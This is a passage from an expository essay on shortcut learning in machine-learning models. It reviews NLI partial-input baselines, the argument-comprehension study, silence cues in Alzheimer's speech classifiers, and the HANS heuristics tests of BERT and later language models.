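In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times and "cat" 49 times, with 88% and 84% of those occurrences, respectively, in contradictions. "Tall" and "because" were associated with "neutral", and "instrument" with "entailment".

These words reflect how people write under time pressure. A quick way to contradict a caption that describes someone's activity is to say that the person is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" was common because so many of the photographs showed dogs. To write an entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and to write a neutral sentence they added a reason or a purpose. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which gave only one worked example. In it, two dogs running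 through a field became "animals outdoors" in the entailment, and the neutral sentence added a stick for some puppies to catch. Length was also a cue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction in SNLI each appeared in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, so no single word could produce the classifier's score of 67%. "It goes by the wording of the hypothesis" is a lower explanation of the classifier's success than "it judges what follows from what", but to predict the answer for any given hypothesis, it would have to include a long list of words and their weights.

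### Was the missing information really necessary?

A baseline can also succeed because the task didn't require the withheld information. In SPR, one of the datasets Poliak and colleagues tested, many hypotheses say that someone or something in the event the premise describes had a certain property, such as being sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while always choosing the most common label would score 65.4% and the best earlier model that had the premise scored 80.6%. But a person can also tell without a premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because the model may be using a regularity of the real world. Whether the model is a Clever Hans predictor depends on whether the task was to use the premise or to give true answers.

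In another collection, FN+, bad grammar tended to accompany the answer "not entailed". A program had made the hypotheses by replacing words in the premise, which sometimes produced sentences like "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of the correct answer and the model's prediction. By their percentages, the rule "entailed if grammatical" matches the correct answer for 149 of the 200 but the model's prediction for only 119. Grammar was therefore a good cue in this sample, but it explains only part of what the model did.

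### The argument-comprehension case

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) investigated a suspiciously good result. Each item in the task gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that link a reason to a claim. Only one warrant supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

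BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, while people without training averaged about 80%. The median run scored 71.2%, and in five runs the model failed to learn the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for words that distinguished right warrants from wrong ones.

They measured how useful a word was, and how much of the data it applied to, using the examples in which the word occurs in exactly one of the two warrants. The word's coverage is the share of the data that these examples make up, and its productivity is the share of these examples in which the warrant containing the word is the right one. Because there are two warrants to choose from, a word is useful if its productivity is above 0.5.

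The strongest single word was "not". Over the whole collection, its productivity was 0.61 and its coverage 0.64. In the test set, though, its productivity was only 0.52, with a coverage of 0.77. A model that chose the warrant with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would expect to score

0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50 = 0.515,

or 51.5%. So "it picks the warrant with 'not'" can't explain a score of 77%. Even BERT's behavior on the examples it found easy pointed elsewhere, since fewer of those depended on "not" than was the case for two simpler models.

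Niven and Kao then withheld parts of the argument. BERT's best run scored 71% with the warrants alone. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% to get 77%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's whole performance. This sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, whose gains don't have to add up. But the median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added.

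Their other experiment is much stronger. They copied every example, negated the claim in the copy and swapped which warrant was right. For example, when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim must score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples and tested on the balanced set, had a median accuracy of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%. Whatever had produced the earlier 77% hardly helped once the answer depended on the claim.

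This shows that the trained classifier didn't follow the argument, but it doesn't show which cues the classifier used instead. Retellings tend to name just a few. Benjamin Heinzerling's 2019 commentary in The Gradient, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, describes a model that relies on "a handful of words like 'not', 'is', or 'do'". Niven and Kao name those words, but they also credit BERT with using subtler combinations of cues, which they don't list. Heinzerling sensibly recommends that researchers routinely damage their data sets in several ways, such as withholding part of the input, shuffling the words or replacing the nouns and verbs at random, and check that scores fall.

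### Silent recordings

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, ran the same kind of test on the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They trained a speech model on the recordings, using one per person so that nobody appeared in both the training and test data. They then trained a model on only the silences, joined together. It reached 98.9% accuracy, slightly higher than the model trained on the full recordings.

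The silences contained background noise, and Liu and colleagues suspected that this noise differed between patients and healthy participants. They removed steady noise, equalized the volume and repeated the experiment. They also ran both versions on Mandarin recordings of the same task from a hospital in Shanghai. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
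|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

Liu and colleagues don't give majority-class rates, but the rate for Pitt can be estimated from their counts. They drew on 168 participants with probable or possible Alzheimer's and 99 healthy ones, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The model therefore seems to have learned nothing from the silences once they were cleaned. Cleaning hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't destroy the useful information in speech. After cleaning, accuracy on the full Pitt recordings was still 82%, which is close to what models achieve on other collections.

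Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' speech and then tested it on only the interviewer's. It still diagnosed the participant correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. An interviewer may talk differently to a patient who is struggling, which could explain part of this, but the room and the microphone are a more likely source of such a large difference. This result is more informative than the silence score about what the speech model relied on, because it comes from that model rather than a new one trained on silence.

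### The 2026 audit

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other clinical collections. They measured performance by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms in each class, and gives larger classes more weight. On TORGO, a collection for dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speech), classifiers using features from the same family of speech models that Liu and colleagues used scored 0.90 with silence and 0.87 with full recordings. On the DAIC-WoZ depression interviews, they scored 0.74 with either. Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often works as well as speech, or better.

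The evidence for each collection is weaker than the Pitt result. Jouaiti and Ma held back about a fifth of the speakers for testing, and TORGO has only 15, so its scores depend on about three people. On DAIC-WoZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so calling everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With another set of features, the classifier scored 0.66 on the full recordings and 0.67 on silence. Silence and speech may do equally well there because the classifier learned almost nothing from either.

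On both collections for Parkinson's disease, the classifier scored lower with silence than with full recordings, at 0.65 against 0.75 on Neurovoz and 0.46 against 0.74 on MDVR-KCL. Every speaker in the fifth collection, UCLASS, stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording was made instead of a diagnosis. It scored 0.89 with silence. This shows that a recording's background can reveal its location, which would become a cue for a diagnosis if patients and healthy speakers were recorded in different places. Jouaiti and Ma say they haven't identified the cues or shown that all of the performance depends on them.

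### Covered lungs

The equivalent test for chest X-rays is to cover the lungs. Jouaiti and Ma report that Haynes, Johnston and Elyan did this in 2024 and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well with the lungs covered. These classifiers must have been able to use something outside the lungs, which is consistent with the X-ray model that grouped scans by the writing on them.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, came to suspect something similar without covering any part of the images. Their models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on and poor on X-rays from new sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that differences between X-ray machines, or in how patients were positioned, may have served as cues. A drop in accuracy on new sources shows that something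 failed to carry over, but covering the lungs shows more about where in the image it was.

### What a successful baseline leaves open

A partial-input baseline is a different model from the one whose success needs explaining, unless researchers test a model that has already learned from the full input. The baseline shows that a cue is enough to reach a certain score on a data set, but not that a model with the full input relies on that cue.

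*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) illustrates this with a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher removes the relevant information, the person has to cheat to get the answers right, but with all the information they might learn to do the task properly.

Similar scores don't prove similar methods either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a collection of examples that people wrote to defeat existing models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. It reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 43.3% in the second round when trained on this collection, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 42.6%. The full model could evidently use premises, since it scored about 86% on MultiNLI and the hypothesis-only version scored about 52%. Their second-round scores were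 close because the examples were too hard for the full model, not because it ignored the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues did test models with the full input. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap supports some reliance, but the easy examples include plain inferences, such as that a dog is an animal, and may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences. A model that used the hypothesis in the same way as the classifier would score 0% on the hard examples, so 72.7% is good evidence that this model also used the premise.

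Srikanth and Rudinger ran a more direct test. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-count model got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis said that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. In the new premise she was on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entailed it.

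They rewrote 300 SNLI examples in this way, 50 for each change from one answer to another. They also edited 300 examples from a related task, which asks whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences in the ordinary data was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and 75% of those from the related task, compared with 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set. The word-count model scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples, so the new wording hadn't made the answers obvious.

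The model used premises a great deal, but the title's "they don't" is too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger report accuracy consistently above 70%, but only 42% where the answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment". Cue words may explain this, since neutral hypotheses often contain telltale additions that remain when the premise changes. In the related task, the model sometimes remained highly confident in the old answer after the edit, which they attribute to cues overriding the context.

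### What a failed baseline leaves open

The converse error is to infer from a baseline's failure that a data set has no cues. Feng and colleagues showed this with a version of SNLI in which they made three copies of each hypothesis and replaced the premises with "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction", one for each copy. The replacement word was also the correct answer. A model given only the hypothesis can only guess, because the same sentence appears with all three answers, while a model also given the premise can score 100% by copying it.

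A baseline with only the premise would catch that trick, so they designed another that neither half reveals. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The pair of words determined the answer:

| Premise word | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

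Every row and every column contains each answer once, so neither word alone helps predict the answer, but the two together determine it without any understanding of the sentences.

Feng and colleagues looked for such cues in the real SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the model now correctly answered "contradiction". Similar training examples had people smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call the word useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since people tend to smile for photographs, but the model was still answering without most of the premise.

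Gururangan and colleagues found a clearer cue that depends on both sentences, so no hypothesis-only baseline could use it. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, but for only 0.2% of the other pairs. If the three answers are equally common, predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is right about 96% of the time, though only 3% of pairs meet that condition.

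### Testing the model that has the full input

Researchers who know the cue can withhold it and leave the task intact. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, did this with language models that solve mathematics problems. In one condition, the prompt gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In another, they trained a model on problems whose number in the list was also the answer. They counted a correct solution as a shortcut if the model got the problem wrong without the hint. Because they chose hard problems, a model might fail one by bad luck, so a large drop in accuracy over many problems is much better evidence of a shortcut than a single changed answer.

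Even if nobody knows the cue, a model trained on both sentences can be tested for reliance on the hypothesis by deleting or replacing the premise at test time. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace it. A model that has never seen a hypothesis alone may behave oddly when given one, they argue, so its answer could reflect either reliance on the hypothesis or the unfamiliar form of the input. For each example where the model answers "entailment" or "contradiction", they substitute the premise of another example chosen at random. The two sentences are now unrelated, so the right answer is almost always "neutral". They use the share of answers that change to measure how far the model depends on the premise.

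A high score from a model given only part of the input is a poor guide to what a model given the full input does. On MultiNLI, hypothesis-only models scored up to 61.7%, and models given both sentences changed only 47% to 82% of their answers when the premise changed. On RTE, a smaller NLI collection where the hypothesis alone was much less predictive of the answer, models given both sentences changed at least 97%. In these two collections, a strong baseline seemed to go with reliance on the hypothesis, but three collections of reading questions didn't show a similar pattern. Their baselines beat the majority-class rate by 32 to 71 points, and models given the full input still changed more than 95% of their answers.

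Elazar and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures. The models changed about 64% of their answers when given a random picture, and about 89% when given a random question. These results suggest that the models relied more on the questions than on the pictures, although the paper describes the reverse. Part of the gap may not reflect inattention to the pictures, because the answer to a yes-or-no question can still be "no" for a different picture. In a hand check of 25 such swaps, the old answer remained correct in four.

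A model may also keep its answer unchanged for a less damaging reason than reliance on a cue. In MultiNLI, people wrote even the neutral hypotheses with the premise in front of them, so the training data rarely pairs unrelated sentences. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences to one model's training data, the share of answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so the ordinary test did not distinguish the two versions.

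A model can also pass this test with a shortcut, such as answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Two randomly chosen sentences rarely do, so the model would correctly change its answer and seem to be judging what the premise implies. To expose this shortcut, a test needs pairs that share their words but in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. Researchers built the test set HANS with such pairs.

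## Setting the cue against the correct answer: the inference models

A cue-conflict test uses inputs on which the cue points to one answer and the correct rule to another. Adding the watermark to the picture of a car was a test of this kind with a single input. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a dataset for testing whether NLI models answer "entailment" just because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. It contains 15,000 sentence pairs on which the cue and the correct rule conflict and 15,000 on which they agree.

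### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned one or more of three heuristics, each of which is a shortcut:

- The lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It wrongly concludes from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. It wrongly concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that "The actor danced".
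- The constituent heuristic answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that "The artist slept".

A complete grammatical unit of the premise is always an unbroken run of words, and every word in such a run appears in the premise. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will make all three mistakes, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic will make only the mistake about the sleeping artist.

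Some of the heuristics are lower than others. Checking for lexical overlap only requires comparing two lists of words. The subsequence heuristic also requires tracking word order, and the constituent heuristic requires analyzing the premise's grammar, which is already a large part of understanding a sentence.

### How HANS works

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the 30 templates. One template pairs sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" with "The actor ran". Pairs for a broader heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so a failure on the lexical overlap pairs can't be due to the subsequence heuristic.

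A model that always follows the heuristics gets everything right in one half of HANS and everything wrong in the other, and so scores 50% overall. Random guessing also gives 50%, so the two halves need separate scores. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) treats poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is probably using the heuristics. That inference is safe only if the errors are concentrated in the half where the heuristics fail.

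Two controls rule out other reasons for failure. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise, "The student read the book". They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction that the templates need. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had only seen "believed" followed by a person would have little basis for knowing this.

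HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They got similar results when they merged those two labels before training instead, so the merging doesn't explain the models' failures.

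HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI. On a sample of the pairs, 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, while an earlier study found an average of 92% for the same population on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause their errors.

### Four models from before 2019

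McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches the words of the two sentences without any information about word order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence of words, and SPINN combines the words by following a diagram of the sentence's grammar. BERT, unlike the other three, was trained on a huge amount of text before its training on MultiNLI. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on the ordinary MultiNLI test and on the six parts of HANS.

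| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap right | Subsequence right | Constituent right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT labeled 84% of the ordinary pairs correctly, but it labeled about 93% of the HANS pairs "entailment" when only half of them are. Its overall score of about 55% on HANS would look like guessing, but the separate scores for entailments and non-entailments show a strong, consistent bias toward "entailment".

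BERT's failures were uneven, though. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on conjunctions such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor", meaning it wrongly answered "entailment" to 61% of them. It answered "entailment" to 77% of the conjunctions where the hypothesis did follow, so it distinguished between the two kinds to some extent. A model that used only lexical overlap would have answered "entailment" to every conjunction.

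BERT's accuracy was also uneven on the constituent pairs. The sentence "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" implies neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. BERT correctly rejected the clause after "if" or a similar word as a conclusion about half the time, but almost never rejected the other clause.

BERT also did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence pairs may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic but make exceptions for some clauses. If it makes exceptions, a full statement of its rule has to include them.

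### Unable or untaught?

A model might fail on HANS because it can't represent the difference between the two sentences, or because its training didn't teach it to use a difference it can represent. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, call these the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the Missed Connection Hypothesis, and point out that both could be true of the same model, for different constructions.

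Decomposable Attention cannot learn to handle subject-object swaps because it receives "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as the same collection of words. ESIM receives the word order but scored almost the same on HANS, so the same failures can have different explanations in different models.

There was already some evidence that BERT could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Goldberg in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires making this distinction. They think training on MultiNLI, a much smaller body of text than BERT had already learned from, is unlikely to have removed this ability.

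Meanwhile, MultiNLI gave BERT little reason to use it. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each heuristic applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because the heuristics are nested, the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274, which include the 1,004. The 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these 133 right by learning to answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears, which is a second shortcut, and still use the lexical overlap heuristic for everything else. Because MultiNLI covers several kinds of text, McCoy and colleagues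 think contradicting pairs are scarce because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and they expect the same scarcity in any NLI dataset made that way. Min and colleagues suggest that workers reused the premise's words to save effort.

### Adding examples that contradict the heuristics

If the training data caused the models' errors, different data should reduce them. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, added them to the MultiNLI training set, which enlarged it by about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention scored only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, as one would expect of a model that doesn't represent word order. It scored 100% on the pairs where the constituent heuristic is wrong, presumably because a single word such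 as "unless" or "probably" often indicates the correct answer.

BERT's MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT could learn to answer the HANS pairs correctly without getting worse at MultiNLI. But a model can memorize templates it has trained on, so perfect scores on them don't show that it learned to judge implication.

McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five further experiments for each model. Each time, they left six of the 30 types out of the added training data and tested the model on those six. BERT's results for some of the withheld types were:

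| Withheld type | Correct answer | Trained on MultiNLI alone | Trained also on the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", with a hypothesis that it was the senator who did | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
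| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100% | 3% |

The first two rows show that BERT could apply what it had learned to new constructions. The passive sentences about the senators and the authors show that it could also learn a new shortcut. When the only passives in the added data were non-entailments, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, although it had previously got them all right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. When the only passives in the added data were entailments, BERT continued to label every passive an entailment. In both cases,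 it seems to have relied on the form of the premise regardless of who did what.

BERT's improvement also carried over partly to an older set of sentence pairs that use the same words in a different order to compare animals, such as a cat that is nastier than a dog. On the short pairs that were not entailments, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues think the gain was smaller on long pairs because most HANS sentences are short.

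Min and colleagues tested the two hypotheses with far fewer examples. If BERT already represented grammar but wasn't using it, a few hundred examples of one construction should improve its answers on other constructions too. If it lacked the representations, it would have to learn each construction separately. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and the object. For instance, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs and trained BERT on MultiNLI plus one of these sets.

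With the largest set, accuracy on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on subject-object swaps reached 100% with 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the MultiNLI training set. Accuracy also rose on other constructions, though the added pairs contained no deliberate examples of them. It rose from 41% to 89% on "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply "The doctors saw the manager", and from 33% to 83% on premises such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw". Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random answers did not produce similar gains, so the benefit came from the grammatical changes and not just from making overlap less reliable.

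This is good evidence for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, but accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and accuracy on subsequence pairs improved only moderately. Adding passive examples directly helped even less with passives, so Min and colleagues think BERT may have lacked a good representation of the passive and needed many more examples to learn it. BERT also became less accurate on pairs where the overlap heuristic gives the right answer, so part of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

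*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports a result that also fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis. On HANS, models trained only on diagrams of each sentence's meaning, which show explicitly who did what to whom, reportedly favored "entailment" even more than models trained on text. (The paper gives one percentage for this but attaches it to the opposite answer, apparently by mistake.) The paper suggests that the models may have learned to rely on how many labels the two diagrams share. If so, giving a model the right information in a convenient form doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

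### One hundred runs of the same model

The scores of 0% on swaps and 39% on conjunctions came from a single BERT model. To see how typical such scores were, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

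On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the 100 models were nearly indistinguishable. Their scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the HANS pairs where a heuristic gives the wrong answer, they differed much more:

| HANS pairs where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
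| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The 2019 model, with 16% on the overlap pairs, was therefore somewhat worse than average, and its 0% on swaps was the lowest possible score. It would be wrong to conclude from that model that BERT can't tell who called whom. But the failures on passives and subsequences are consistent enough to attribute to training BERT on MultiNLI.

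The variation also means that an explanation in terms of overlap applies to a particular trained model, not to BERT in general. It may need very few exceptions for a run that scored 5% on the overlap pairs and many for one that scored 55%. MultiNLI scores don't distinguish these runs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen think many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small accidents of training decide which one a model reaches. Later analysis of the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lie in different basins from those that did badly. Basins are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

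Even the better models may still use overlap. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) describes experiments that switched off individual attention heads, the components BERT uses to relate words to one another. Switching off a single head cut performance on subject-object swaps by more than 40%, and switching off three cut it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper concludes that these heads depend on a core of other heads that carry out the heuristics. If that is right, a model that handles swaps correctly still detects overlap and then corrects for word order, so knowing that it uses overlap would not be enough to predict its answers.

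### Language models since 2019

The 2019 scores come from small models trained specifically on MultiNLI. BERT still behaves the same way when trained like this. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the pairs where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer. A version trained to rely less on the shortcuts the method found averaged 54.3% on those pairs over three runs, with large differences between runs. Its MultiNLI score fell by about one point.

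Large language models usually get the task in a prompt instead, sometimes with a few solved examples. The early results were poor. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that this model, which has 530 billion adjustable parameters, scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. With more examples, its score rose to 60.0% and then 73.2%, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50%. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) used grammatical tasks, including an NLI task, to test whether models learn the real rule or a superficial one from such examples. They found large differences among models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families.

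GPT-4 did much better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) gives its results on all three types of pairs under four ways of prompting, evidently split by whether the heuristic gives the right answer. GPT-4 scored 99.3% to 100% where the lexical overlap heuristic was wrong, slightly better than where the heuristic was right, so lexical overlap plainly doesn't explain its behavior on those pairs. It scored 80% to 94% where the constituent heuristic was wrong. Where the subsequence heuristic was wrong, it scored only 61% to 74%, compared with 91% to 98% where that heuristic was right. Some of the subsequence sentences are difficult for people too, but the crowd workers' errors on HANS as a whole didn't lean toward "entailment" as GPT-4's did.

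The older GPT-3.5's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When the lexical overlap heuristic gave the wrong answer, the model scored 83.8% with one prompt and 38.7% with another. With the less favorable prompt, it scored 9.3% when the constituent heuristic gave the wrong answer and 96.7% when it gave the right one, much like the models of 2019. An explanation of a prompted model's behavior therefore has to specify the prompt wording it applies to.

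There is little evidence on newer models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lost in Inference* that developers rarely report NLI scores when they release a large language model. The developers of the leading 2026 models do not seem to have published any scores for HANS. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which had not had the further training that turns them into assistants. All six did rather poorly on HANS when given no examples and much better when given even one. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

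Size still matters among more recent models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small assistant model, scored 52.3% on HANS with solved examples in the prompt. Amplifying some attention heads that help the model track grammatical relations raised the score to 54.9%. Since these are overall scores, they don't show whether Gemma was following the heuristics or guessing.

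Surface similarity may still influence larger models in other tasks. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to judge inferences about metaphors less accurately when the two sentences shared less wording. This is weaker evidence than a cue-conflict test would give, because pairs with less shared wording also tended to be longer and may simply have been harder.

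Models may score well on HANS partly because they saw it in training. McCoy and colleagues put the pairs and the code that generates them online in 2019, and many papers have since reprinted examples. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two Llama-style models they had trained themselves for strings of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in HANS, and found almost none. This suggests that those two models had little exposure to HANS, but they didn't examine GPT-4's training data. The search could also have missed a lot, since many HANS sentences are shorter than eight words and anyone can generate new pairs from the same templates. Newly written tests reduce the risk. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) introduces one with premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs", which contains the phrase "the dog laughs" although it is the girl who laughs.

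## Scoring the rival explanations for lowness and length

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts. To find out whether "it goes by overlap" is the shorter explanation of its behavior as well as the lower one, we can compare it with its rival in four steps:

1. Fix the domain, the set of inputs that both explanations have to cover.
2. Measure agreement, the share of those inputs on which each explanation predicts what the system did, right or wrong.
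3. Count the exceptions and calculate how much it takes to list them.
4. Rank the capacities that the explanations posit.

The ranking comes last because it depends most on judgment. Someone who starts with it may settle on the lower explanation without checking how much it predicts.

### The length of a list of exceptions

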